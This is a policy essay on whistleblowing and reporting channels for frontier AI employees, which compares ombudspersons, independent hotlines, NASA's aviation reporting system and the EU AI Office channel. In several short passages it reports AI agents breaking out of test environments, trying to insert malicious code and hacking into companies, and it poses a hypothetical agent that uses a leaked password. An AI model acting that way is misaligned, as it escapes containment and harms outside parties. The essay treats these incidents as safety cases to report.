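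The law removes some of OpenAI's discretion over how it handles the most serious concerns. If the researcher is a covered employee and her concern about the shortened tests involves a catastrophic risk, OpenAI must send her monthly updates, whether or not it calls its review an investigation. The directors should also hear of the concern even if Compliance sees no reason to escalate it, but a quarterly report could reach them weeks after the launch. These duties apply only above a very high threshold, so a company could handle most risk-related concerns without telling the reporter or the board.

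The law does not require the people running the channel to be independent of management. A compliance department that reports to the chief executive could run it lawfully if it protects anonymity and sends the updates. Meta, for example, told the institute in 2026 that it was developing a process for reporting catastrophic risks, anonymously if staff prefer. All reports would ultimately go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Two of those recipients could well have approved the decision that worried the employee.

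### Ethics boards and internal audit

Researchers had proposed more independent contact points inside AI companies before the right-to-warn letter. In 2023 Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier examined how a company could set up an AI ethics board, and they considered having it receive concerns from whistleblowers. Members from outside the company would have less to lose from a delayed launch than its managers. But a board that meets every few weeks is poorly suited to an employee who needs advice immediately. If the board also reviews model releases, it may receive complaints about decisions it approved.

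In a separate paper that year, Schuett argued that companies trying to build very advanced AI should have an internal audit team. Such a team continually checks whether a company's risk management works, reports directly to the board of directors, and is independent of senior management. One benefit he listed was that the team could serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. He warned that there was little empirical evidence for the benefits he listed and that they depend on auditors who are able and willing to find fault.

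Internal audit would fill a gap at OpenAI, where Compliance decides whether a safety concern goes any further. Auditors could examine the shortened tests directly and report their findings independently to the directors. However, they are poorly suited to confidential conversations, because an auditor who learns of a serious weakness has to follow it up, as a compliance officer might.

### What a company ombudsperson would add

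A company ombudsperson would be most useful before anyone files a report. A researcher could describe the problem off the record and find out whether it looked like misconduct, an AI safety concern or a matter covered by SB 53. At OpenAI, the category she reports under affects whether she gets an investigation and a deadline. The ombudsperson could also warn her if a detail in her draft would identify her, and tell her when she needs a lawyer. Anthropic's route for informal inquiries may do some of this, but only for questions about its Responsible Scaling Policy.

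With the employee's permission, the ombudsperson should be able to take a concern directly to a committee of non-executive directors, without asking Compliance or the chief executive. The committee should have to reply in writing, with reasons, by a deadline that is shorter when a launch is close. The reply should address both the danger itself and whether the right people made the decision. Directors who accept the risk would have to do so knowingly and sign their names to that decision.

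The ombudsperson could also follow up after an investigation, which current policies do badly. In both years, the institute gave every company 0 for checking for retaliation for at least 12 months after an investigation. An ombudsperson could contact the employee several times during those months and, with permission, tell the directors if the employee's work or pay had changed. Each year the office could publish how many concerns it received, their general subjects and how many reached the board. In a small company, the subjects would have to be broad enough not to identify anyone.

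To be credible, the office would need protection from the people it might embarrass. The directors' committee, rather than the chief executive, should appoint the ombudsperson for a fixed term, set the budget, and be able to dismiss the ombudsperson only for stated reasons. Paying the ombudsperson in cash would be safer than paying in company shares, because an ombudsperson with shares could lose money by helping to delay a product. The office should serve contractors, former staff and outside evaluators as well as employees. It would also need access to people who can judge technical evidence. Two of the companies in the 2025 survey said their whistleblowing staff could already consult internal AI experts in confidence.

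The ombudsperson could not also serve as the channel that SB 53 requires, because that channel has to track cases and report on them, and an organisational ombuds keeps no permanent records. Nuclear operators' employee concerns programs receive and investigate concerns in one office, but employees can't assume that what they say there will stay confidential. An AI company would do better to keep its formal channel and add a separate ombudsperson. Employees would need a clear warning that talking to the ombudsperson may not count as reporting to the company.

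Even a well-designed ombudsperson's office would be limited by being part of the company. The ombudsperson could not order more tests or delay a launch. The directors could still close the office, or underfund it at the end of a term. Like other employees, the ombudsperson would owe the company confidentiality and so could not tell the public that the company had ignored a warning. Outsiders would therefore have little reason to treat the ombudsperson's silence as a sign that all was well. If the directors heard the researcher's concern and released the model anyway, the ombudsperson could tell her how to contact a regulator but would have nobody left to persuade inside the company.

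## Independent hotlines and expert advice services for the whole industry

Employees who don't trust an office that their employer pays for can already get advice outside the company. A few small services answer questions from AI staff wherever they work, but none can make a company answer a question. One of these services opened within three months of the first detailed proposal for an industry hotline.

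### Frazier's hotline

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposed a hotline in MIT Technology Review's *Why We Need an AI Safety Hotline* (2024). He expected the process in the right-to-warn letter to be formal, with the board, the regulator and the outside body each recording a report and probably investigating it. He thought many employees wanted a less formal option at an earlier stage. On a podcast, William Saunders had described wanting a neutral expert to tell him whether a worry was serious enough to justify such a high-stakes step. Ideally, the expert would say it wasn't, and he could go back to work reassured.

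Frazier suggested staffing the hotline with volunteers who have the right expertise, such as AI doctoral students and retired industry workers. An employee would phone anonymously and talk to someone who knew good safety practice and could explain the formal options. He thought government officials would suit the job less well because they often lack the expertise and employees would find calling them intimidating. Few employees will go straight from complaining to colleagues to addressing a board or a regulator, and he expected more to speak up if there were an easier step in between.

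Frazier took the idea of a neutral listener from ombuds offices, and pointed to US federal agencies where people had raised and settled problems sooner because such a person was available. But his hotline would do only part of an ombuds office's job, because a volunteer on a phone line can't talk to the caller's managers. He left open how the hotline would pass on urgent reports, protect the calls and find enough volunteers. The volunteers would also have conflicts of interest. A doctoral student may be about to apply for a job at the caller's company, and a retired engineer may still own shares in it.

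### How Third Opinion works

In December 2024 OAISIS, a Berlin non-profit since renamed AIWI, launched Third Opinion, a written version of much the same idea. It announced the service in *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024). Karl Koch said in an August 2025 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, that one of OpenAI's 2024 whistleblowers had helped develop Third Opinion.

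The employee first writes a question that contains nothing confidential and doesn't point to her or her company. According to AIWI's *Third Opinion*, she submits it through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to an open-source program called GlobaLeaks. She gets login details and has to keep checking back, because AIWI stores no address where it could notify her. Staff then arrange an anonymous call, with her camera off and without her real name, to refine the question and agree on whom to ask.

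AIWI has no standing panel and recruits experts for each question. The employee can suggest researchers and can insist on knowing who each expert is before they see the question. The experts must have no meaningful tie to her company, and they accept confidentiality terms before they read anything. If there is time, they can hold what *Launching Third Opinion* calls a Delphi round, in which experts usually see one another's answers and revise their own. AIWI relays the answers and any follow-up questions, and deletes the exchange after 21 days of inactivity.

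If she is still worried, AIWI introduces her to a support organisation whose lawyers can hear the confidential details under legal privilege. Where the law permits, AIWI also puts the experts in touch with those lawyers. This contact matters because most whistleblower support organisations have no AI specialists, as AIWI acknowledges in its *Contact Hub*.

The open-source software partly provides the verifiable anonymity that the right-to-warn signatories wanted, but an employee still can't check what AIWI is running on its server in Germany. AIWI also warns that many of the risks are on the user's side. It recommends that employees use a private computer and a café's network, and disguise their writing style with a language model running on their own machine.

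### Asking about a skipped test

Suppose an engineer learns that her team ran its cyberattack test only on an earlier version of a model, not the final one. The earlier version passed, and managers decided that was enough. The launch is a month away, and she can't tell whether this is a sensible way to save time or a serious lapse.

She can't ask Third Opinion whether her company should have repeated the test on this model, because that would disclose an unpublished fact. AIWI's rule of thumb is to consider whether a well-informed colleague who read the question could work out who sent it. AIWI suggests asking about thresholds and public precedents instead. She could ask when a developer can rely on a test of an earlier version, which later changes require a repeat, and what the leading companies have published about their practice.

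An expert might reply that the earlier result is good enough if the model scored far below the danger level and changed little afterwards, but not if it later received more coding training or new tools. The engineer knows that her model had several more weeks of coding training after the test. She now has a reason to worry and an argument she can make to her manager without revealing its source.

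No expert could tell her whether the model was dangerous, or that another team had quietly rerun the test. Giving more detail would get her a more useful answer but also make her easier to identify. Gathering answers also takes time, about three weeks in AIWI's own example of Tom, an AI company employee who asks whether his company should publish its test results. AIWI says it can try to go faster, but if the answers took that long, our engineer would have roughly a week left before the launch.

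### Psst and the lab-employee consultations

Psst, a non-profit that Amber Scorah and Jennifer Gibson co-founded, is for people who have facts they may want to disclose. An employee places an encrypted account in Psst's online safe, where it can stay until someone else reports a similar concern. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab designed the system, which it calls an "information escrow" in *Identity verification and collective safety with Psst*. The lab wanted employees to be able to prove where they work while revealing as little else as possible.

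When two accounts match, each depositor can get privileged advice from a lawyer through Psst, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The team may then take the story to a journalist it trusts. Gibson, the legal director, told TIME that a later version might use a secure language model to match accounts, so that even she would not read one until it had a match. Workers don't need a match to get help. AIWI's *Psst.org* lists legal, strategic and financial support for current and former tech workers at any stage, with a fast track for urgent cases.

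Escrow works best for something many people have seen, such as a gagging clause in everyone's exit papers. It works poorly for the skipped test, because perhaps five people know about it and the model may be released before a second one comes forward. The engineer would also be giving confidential information to a private body, and whistleblower law may not protect that disclosure.

In 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman offered a simpler service in *Safety consultations for AI lab employees*. He ran AI Lab Watch, which tracked what AI companies did about safety, and he invited current and incoming staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft AI and Meta AI to book confidential calls. He offered to explain what the companies had promised and done, and to put potential whistleblowers in touch with former lab staff, employment lawyers and media advisers.

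Our engineer could quickly learn from a call like that whether her company had publicly promised to test final versions. But the service depended on one person, who called it experimental and committed to it for only a month. When a commenter asked for strong evidence that he could be trusted with secrets, he replied that he couldn't really make this "legible". He also wished he had a proper system for anonymous contact. An office would have a record to point to once it was established, but it would face the same question at first.

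### What AI staff told AIWI

AIWI's description of Third Opinion doesn't say how many people have used it. The closest figures come from The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers in every sector. The Signals Network's *2025* (2026) reports 556 requests for help that year, more than triple the 2024 total, and direct support for 79 whistleblowers. Its *Whistleblowers & AI* puts technology and AI at 11% of its cases. If that share applies to the 79, The Signals Network directly supported about nine people from the whole tech sector.

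Such services could work well and still handle few cases. Koch told The Cognitive Revolution that probably only a few thousand people worldwide are in a position to see the most serious problems, and that the number who ever need to blow the whistle could be in the dozens. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* tracked 30 selected anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 of which concerned AI safety. AIWI says insiders raised those 16 through journalists, but the count doesn't show whether they had sought advice first.

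AIWI also surveyed AI company insiders in 2025. It sent separate links for each company through its own network, then put out an open call for other insiders to take part. While the survey was still open, Koch gave these interim results:

- About half of respondents had low confidence in their ability to judge risks.
- None was confident that government would understand their concern or act on it.
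- Around 90% or more could not name a whistleblower support organisation.
- 55% worked at a company that said it had a whistleblowing policy, but did not know that it existed.

Respondents strongly supported having one dedicated place to report. One, quoted in AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), wanted a channel where staff could feel certain that sharing information was "both authorized and appropriate".

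AIWI has quoted the survey in several places without saying how many people answered, so 55% could mean 11 people out of 20. People who hear about a survey from a whistleblowing charity are also more likely than their colleagues to distrust their employer. The result about judging risks is the easiest to believe because it fits what Saunders wanted from an expert and what AIWI heard in its interviews. The result about support organisations suggests that an advice service would have to put much of its effort into publicising itself.

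AIWI later developed a survey with Coventry University that is open to employees of six companies, and it plans to publish a report. The survey includes trivial questions that only an insider could answer, to catch impostors. AIWI promises respondents that it collects no metadata, but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. There may be an innocent explanation for this. An industry-wide office would also have difficulty checking that callers are genuine without learning who they are.

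### An office that could question companies

Nobody has yet built an industry-wide office that can both advise staff and question their employers. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, has described a case in which one might have helped. He tested GPT-4 for OpenAI as an outsider in 2022 and thought the testing project was too small and the safety measures ineffective. When he asked, OpenAI would not tell him whether there was a launch date or what level of control the model had to reach first. After consulting friends, he went to the board, and the company dropped him from the project. A few weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and he saw that it had better controls than he had feared. The refusal to answer had left him with a much worse impression than the facts justified. A trusted third party who was allowed to question OpenAI could have spared both sides some of the misunderstanding.

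Companies would join the office by contract. Each would agree that its employees, contractors, former staff and outside testers could share confidential information with the office without breaching their agreements. Stricter rules would apply to the most dangerous technical details. Staff of companies that did not join could still call, but they could ask only general questions, as they do with Third Opinion.

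Donations or a levy on members could fund the office. Twenty staff at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year. Split among six companies, that is about $1.7 million each, roughly what three Anthropic engineers earn on the self-reported pay figures. The companies could easily afford this, but the office would depend on it, so members should pay several years in advance, with no refund for leaving. Donations would make the office less dependent on the companies, but donors can lose interest, and AIWI was still raising money in 2025 for a single legal study. It would be sensible for donors to fund the advice line and the levy to fund the questioning, so that the advice line could continue if the companies left.

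With a caller's permission, the office would send written questions to a named executive. It could hide the source by asking every member the same questions. After hearing about the skipped test, it would ask all six companies which dangerous-capability tests they had run on the final version of their latest model and which they had run only on earlier versions. If it sent questions like this every month, the engineer's managers would have little reason to suspect a complaint.

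The company would have ten working days to reply, or two if a launch was close, and the executive would sign the reply. If the company refused, or the reply didn't settle the concern, the office would write to the directors. Each year the office would publish how many questions each member had left unanswered. The contract could also let the office take a refusal to arbitration.

The best argument for a single office for the whole industry is that it would hear from every company. One skipped test may be an oversight, but if staff at three companies describe the same shortcut within a few months, and each blames pressure from rivals, competition is probably the cause. No company's own ombudsperson could see that pattern. Aviation already collects confidential safety reports from across its industry for this reason. AI has far fewer potential reporters, so an office that received a dozen concerns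 a year would struggle to tell a pattern from chance, and would probably learn more from the monthly questions than from the calls.

However, the office would have no legal power and could not enter a company without its consent. Companies with the most to hide would be the least likely to join, and a member could leave when the questions became awkward. An outside body can meet hostility even when it offers help. AIWI told Transformer that it had offered help, both before and after its campaign began, to the company that sent it the cease-and-desist letter. Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Psst's Scorah in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that under voluntary self-policing a company shares only what it wants and hides the rest. They were criticising safety pledges, but the argument applies equally to a voluntary ombudsperson.

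A company could also lie, and the office, with no right to search its records, might never find out. A signed answer would still make lying riskier, because an insider who knew it was false could contact the office again or go to a regulator. Companies would also worry about rivals learning their secrets, so the office couldn't borrow staff from its members, even though their employees know the most about the newest models.

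A legislature could require every large developer to join and respond to the office, which would remove the need for their consent while keeping the office privately run. Until then, the office's founders would do best to open the advice line first, because they can do that without any company's permission. They could then remove identifying details from callers' questions and use them to show companies which questions their own staff can't get answered.

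## Aviation: confidential safety reports sent to NASA

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects confidential reports of hazards from people who fly, direct and repair aircraft in the United States. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes the safety rules and punishes people who break them. People have sent ASRS more than two million reports, many of them about their own mistakes. ASRS is not an ombudsperson, because its staff don't advise the people who report or press anyone to act on their behalf. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report that SB 53 drew on, cites ASRS as an example of confidential reporting.

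### Why the reports go to NASA

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines Flight 514 hit a ridge on its way into Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to warn pilots at other airlines. The airline, United, said it had also told the FAA that the wording of clearances confused its crews. In *Secret is safe*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, former ASRS director Linda Connell recalled that the FAA hadn't known what to do with the information.

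The FAA set up its own reporting program in spring 1975 and received no reports in six months. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces distrust of the agency to an earlier FAA study of near collisions. Aviation groups that had helped gather the data believed the agency had manipulated it or left it out. The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, told the FAA that the system would not work if the agency received the reports.

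The FAA turned to NASA, which already had researchers studying human error and had no power to fine a pilot or suspend a licence. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. It received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to Billings, who managed the project. Connell says the FAA's deputy administrator had also insisted on strong immunity for people who filed reports, so NASA's involvement may not fully explain the increase from zero.

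The FAA and NASA both fund the system. The FAA has promised not to ask for the reports, and NASA has promised not to hand them over, unless they concern crimes or accidents. Otherwise, the FAA can read reports only after NASA has removed the names. Pilots, airlines and other users also have a say through an advisory committee that helped to develop the program. FAA's *NASA Reporting* describes the committee as a major factor in the program's success.

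### One report from filing to alert

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes a typical report in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. He was flying around California when another radio call drowned out part of an instruction from air traffic control. The controller had told him to remain clear of the restricted airspace around a busy airport, but he thought he was cleared to enter and flew through a corner of it. Nothing happened, but the same confusion could have killed someone on another day, so he reported it to NASA.

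NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how NASA handles a report. Staff stamp it with the date and time, and two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read it within five working days. They refer reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator. The referred reports keep the reporter's name. Among the remaining reports, the analysts combine any that describe the same event into one record.

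If the account is unclear, an analyst may phone the reporter. In 1979 about 16% of reports needed a call, and analysts reached the reporter in about 70% of those cases. A good account of an error often depends on details the reporter didn't think to include, such as what they expected to hear on the radio.

NASA then detaches the strip that carries the reporter's name and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy. Analysts delete anything else that might identify the reporter or other people in the report, and an airport may appear in the database as "ZZZ". After a final check, the coded record enters the database and NASA destroys the original. Only about 7% of reports reach the public database, according to AOPA.

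The system is confidential rather than anonymous. NASA briefly knows who the reporter is, which lets its analysts ask the reporter questions. But the reporter has to trust NASA, so the system falls short of the verifiable anonymity that the right-to-warn signatories wanted. The FAA says that no one has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management, and that record may reassure pilots more than a technical guarantee would.

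When a report describes a fixable hazard, the analysts send an anonymized alert to whoever has the authority to fix it. They send an Alert Bulletin for urgent hazards and a For Your Information notice for less urgent ones. In one case, pilots complained of blinding glare from the mirrors of an FAA-approved solar power plant in the California desert. ASRS issued an alert, the complaints also reached the California Energy Commission, and the operators eventually repositioned the mirrors. ASRS wasn't solely responsible for the change, but it gave pilots from different companies one place to report a hazard that none of their employers controlled.

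In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 250 reports. Alerts don't always lead to action. Of the 130 alerts that ASRS sent in its first quarter, 108 had received a response by the time Billings wrote, and work was under way on 70.

NASA counted 106,087 reports in 2023 and says it now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. Most come through airlines' own reporting systems. *Supporting Statement*, a September 2025 NASA filing, gives an upper estimate of 126,000 aviation reports a year, of which airlines would forward 107,100. Many pilots therefore tell their employer and NASA at the same time. Processing costs about $3 million a year, according to the filing, or roughly $24 a report at that volume.

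### When a reporter escapes a penalty

The FAA may not use a report to NASA, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. But the agency may learn about the same event from radar or a witness. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) covers that situation. The agency can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

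1. The violation was inadvertent.

2. It did not involve a criminal offence, an accident, or conduct that shows a lack of qualification or competence.

3. In the five years before the event, the FAA had not found in any enforcement action that the person broke aviation law or regulations.

4. The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

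The returned strip is the proof. Unlike Eve in Saunders's example, a pilot gives up little anonymity by showing it, because the FAA has already opened a case against them.

The original waiver was broader. A single report protected everyone involved in an incident, even if other people had witnessed the incident. In 1979 Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, tried to abolish the waiver, saying it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the agency completed 324. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

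The aviation groups replied that the information was worth tolerating some abuse for. Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, examined Bond's figures and found that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA didn't, or couldn't, check with NASA within the 45 days allowed. Bond compromised. Since then, the waiver has protected only people who file a report and can prove they did, and the FAA can finish its investigation. The FAA also wrote the ban on using reports for enforcement into its regulations.

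Pilots kept reporting after the change. ASRS used to receive a little over 5,000 reports a year, and it now receives that many in about two weeks. Much of the growth comes from airlines forwarding reports electronically, but limited immunity has evidently been enough to keep the system going. Immunity also isn't the only motive for reporting, since about 42% of reports have nothing to do with broken rules, according to AOPA.

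Bond backed down because pilots were organised and had allies in Congress. The Air Line Pilots Association alone had 30,000 members. Frontier AI staff have no comparable organisation, so a company or agency could withdraw a promise to them with much less resistance. Any protection they get should be written into law or a signed contract from the start.

### The Boeing 737 MAX reports

The number of reports is a poor measure of how safe flying is. Intake fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. Several people may report one event while nobody reports another, so no one can calculate an accident rate from the totals. NASA warns users of its *ASRS Database Online* that it doesn't check whether reports are true. It also can't inspect an aircraft, demand documents or order a repair.

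These limits mattered after a Boeing 737 MAX 8 flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Early findings pointed to MCAS, an automatic system meant to prevent a stall. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX 8 also crashed, killing 157. The Dallas Morning News then searched the ASRS database and found complaints about the aircraft that five US pilots had filed soon after the first crash, according to its lead reporter in KLCC's *Pilots Voiced Concerns To Federal Database About Boeing 737 Max 8 Jets* (2019).

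*US Pilots Reported Problems With Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), from the news agency AFP, counted at least four reports of the nose suddenly pitching down. These probably weren't a missed warning. In two cases the crew recovered quickly by disconnecting the autopilot, and HeraldNet noted that the problem they described did not appear to be related to MCAS.

One captain's complaint came closer to the real problem. The captain wrote in November that it was "unconscionable" for the company and federal authorities to let pilots fly the MAX without adequate training or full information about how its systems differed, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). It was unclear whether any of the reports led the FAA or the airlines to act. An FAA spokesman pointed out that the pilots had filed them directly with NASA. NASA could still have sent the FAA an alert without any names, but the spokesman's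 reply shows how an agency can use its distance from a reporting system as an excuse.

The pilots wrote after the Lion Air crash, so their reports can't show whether ASRS could have prevented it, but they do show who uses the system. The NTSB later traced part of the problem to what Boeing and the FAA had assumed, when certifying the design, about how pilots would recognise and respond to a failure. Airline pilots had little chance of spotting a faulty assumption in documents that only engineers and certification staff had seen. Anyone may write to ASRS, but NASA designed its forms for pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators.

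In April 2019, whistleblowers with other kinds of inside knowledge began contacting the Senate Commerce Committee. Its staff investigated for the next 20 months and concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions during the MAX's recertification. ASRS could have recorded such an allegation but had no way to establish whether it was true.

A safety researcher at an AI company is often in a position more like a Boeing engineer's than an airline pilot's. The researcher sees test results and design decisions before release, and the most important question may be whether the company told outsiders the truth about those results and decisions.

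### What AI proposals have borrowed

Most proposals to copy ASRS are meant to collect reports of incidents rather than the concerns of worried employees. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub inspired partly by ASRS. ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) describes how such a hub could keep contributors' names from everyone except its own staff. The hub's forms would accept as much information as possible but require very little, so that companies could report without fear of leaking secrets.

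In August 2026 members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group, proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents it as a way for organisations to learn confidentially from AI security incidents. SAFE would give companies no formal legal protection when they disclose damaging details, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). The alliance expects the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing threat information to be enough. In aviation, by contrast, the FAA issued a new order in October 2026 protecting certain safety information that industry groups share voluntarily, according to Ryan's *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (2026).

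Accascina likes the comparison with ASRS but thinks SAFE lacks the most important part, a public body in NASA's role. Participating organisations would run the exchange, with governments only as observers. He also worries about who will decide when it is safe to publish a lesson, since a company may treat a lesson that embarrasses it as dangerous to the public. He suggests keeping reports confidential and publishing the lessons by default.

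A bigger difference for employees is who decides what to report. Individuals write the reports that NASA receives, even when an airline forwards them, whereas under SAFE, organisations would decide what to share about themselves. SAFE would not help an engineer whose managers preferred to keep an incident quiet unless she could file on her own. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats who submits reports as a separate design choice. That choice may be the most important one for an office meant to hear from AI staff.

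### Keeping reports away from whoever can punish

ASRS separates people who file reports from the FAA because the FAA can take away a pilot's licence. AI researchers have no licence to lose and are more likely to fear their employers. An AI reporting office would therefore have to be independent of the companies to offer similar protection, even if it was already independent of the regulator. A hotline run by a company's compliance team would not meet this requirement, even if it kept names confidential.

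A charity could fill NASA's role instead of a government agency. CHIRP, the UK's confidential reporting programme for aviation, began in 1982 and is an independent charity. Like NASA, a charity can't waive a regulator's penalties itself. NASA relies on the FAA's promise to waive them, and a charity that took reports from AI employees would need a similar binding promise from each company whose staff used it.

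The waiver needs more adaptation because the FAA's circular protects pilots from FAA penalties but not from action by their airlines. NASA also runs a similar system for railway workers, C3RS, under agreements between the Federal Railroad Administration and individual rail companies. NASA says the protections available across the two systems include protection from action by an employer, which presumably comes from the rail agreements. AI staff would need that protection, so the railway version is probably the better model.

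Suppose an engineer accidentally leaves a working password in a test environment, and an AI agent uses it to get into another company's server. She stops the agent within minutes. Like Accascina, she has broken a rule by mistake and learned something that other people need to know. Under an AI version of the waiver, she would have 10 days to tell the outside office, and her employer would agree in advance not to discipline her for the mistake or for sharing the details. The agreement would exclude deliberate violations and crimes, as the FAA's waiver does. The office could then ask every company to check its test environments for working passwords.

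In a reader comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after the summer's series of containment failures. He also noted that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft without anyone filing a report, while the public knew nothing about the AI failures until the companies disclosed them. A company gains little from immunity if it is unlikely to be caught. This is a strong objection to giving companies immunity, but not to giving it to the engineer. Her employer has logs that may show what she did, so she has good reason to want protection before someone reads them. The company could remain fully liable.

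Flores's point also supports making some reports compulsory. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) calls for a legal duty to report AI incidents that occur after deployment, based partly on aviation and nuclear power. Such a duty would still leave out much of what staff see inside a company before deployment, and reporting thresholds would exclude more. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. A voluntary system could collect reports of events below any threshold, as ASRS does.

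### Few reporters, unusual events and management decisions

ASRS depends on a large volume of reports. Thousands of crews fly the same routes and use the same charts and procedures, so if one crew finds an instruction confusing, another probably will too. Analysts with long experience of flying can recognise the problem quickly. An AI office would also need expert analysts, but they would have seen fewer comparable cases and their knowledge would go out of date sooner.

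The office would also receive far fewer reports than ASRS, which averaged about 400 a month in its early days. Even if one in ten of the few thousand insiders Koch had in mind filed a report each year, the total would be a few hundred a year. Removing names would also do less to protect people who work on small teams.

This difference may shrink for near misses involving AI agents. GovAI describes AI agents that broke out of test environments, tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and hacked into a major technology company, all within a few months. As companies run more agents, the same failures are likely to recur at several of them. Such near misses suit the ASRS model well because they have a date, a sequence of events and a fix that other companies can copy, and they often involve an honest mistake.

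ASRS is poorly suited to complaints about management decisions. Suppose the engineer's colleague believes that executives shortened the containment tests to release a model before a rival did. No equipment has failed, and he has no mistake to confess. If the office followed NASA's procedure, it would remove his name and send an alert to the people with the authority to fix the problem, who are the same executives and already know what they decided. He needs someone to find out before the release whether the shorter tests were adequate, but ASRS was not meant to investigate complaints or to resolve them by a deadline.

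An AI version of ASRS should therefore take reports of near misses and leave disputes over launches to an office that can question companies, such as the industry-wide one described earlier. The two could share a single intake form, so that employees don't have to work out which office they need. Analysts would have to spot disputes on the day they arrived, because NASA's five working days for a first reading would be too slow if a launch was only days away. They would also have to pass each dispute on, with the employee's consent, before removing the employee's name, because the second office couldn't follow up without it.

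## Offices hosted by a regulator or an AI safety institute

A government office could demand answers from companies that would ignore a charity or an industry body. The EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, already takes reports from AI company staff through a whistleblowing channel it opened on 24 November 2025. AIWI called the channel the first in the world to specialise in AI.

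### The EU AI Office's channel

Anyone who learned something through a professional connection with an AI developer can use the channel. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies, and AIWI adds suppliers. An outside tester would probably qualify too.

The office's main task is to investigate breaches of the AI Act. It also welcomes information about other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust, so an employee doesn't have to identify a broken rule to report a concern. But its enforcement powers come from the Act, so it refers other cases to authorities in the member states. If no European law covers a concern, there may be no one who can act on it.

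Reporters can write in any official EU language and attach documents. According to the European Commission, they can then use a secure inbox to follow the case and answer questions anonymously. Three dedicated staff members receive every report and need the reporter's consent to share identifying details with anyone else. The office voluntarily adopted the confidentiality standards that EU law requires of national authorities. AIWI, which advised on the channel's policies, thinks the safeguards look promising but can't verify how they work in practice.

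The staff also do some of an ombudsperson's work. They advise people on the reporting process and on whether this is the right channel. AIWI expects them to give feedback even when a concern does not involve a violation. Unlike an ombudsperson, they work for the body that investigates.

The office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to decide within 14 working days whether it has authority over the case. It aims to explain what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. These deadlines would be too long for the engineer with the skipped cyberattack test and a launch a month away. Parts of the AI Act that took effect in August 2026 require companies to test models proactively, according to ITPro's *Reports*, so the office could well have authority if her company offers the model in Europe. But she might not learn that until about ten days before the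 launch, or hear what the office had done until two months after it. The office may work faster than it promises, but it doesn't set shorter deadlines when a release is close.

The engineer could use the channel from California. AIWI compares this to the whistleblower program at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which gave 20% of its 2021 awards to people outside the United States. She would get the office's confidentiality and expertise, but EU law would protect her against retaliation only if it governed her contract. She might qualify for SEC protection if her evidence showed that the company had misled shareholders, but that would require a separate procedure.

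Trade secrets pose another risk for her. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal think tank LawAI, explains that US law gives immunity to someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. The law does not list officials in Brussels, so she should see a lawyer before sending any documents.

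For the channel's first eight months, confidentiality was the main safeguard, even for people working in the EU. Pingen reported in January 2026 that the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which forbids retaliation, would cover reports of AI Act breaches from 2 August. That date has passed, so the protection should now apply, although the Commission does not appear to have announced that it has begun. The Commission also does not appear to have published how many reports the channel has received, so AI staff cannot tell whether others have used it and got a useful answer.

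### California's Attorney General

SB 53 protects covered employees who report evidence of a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the state's Attorney General or federal authorities. AIWI expected the Attorney General to set up a dedicated channel for these reports. The act requires large developers to run an internal channel, but employees do not have to use it first.

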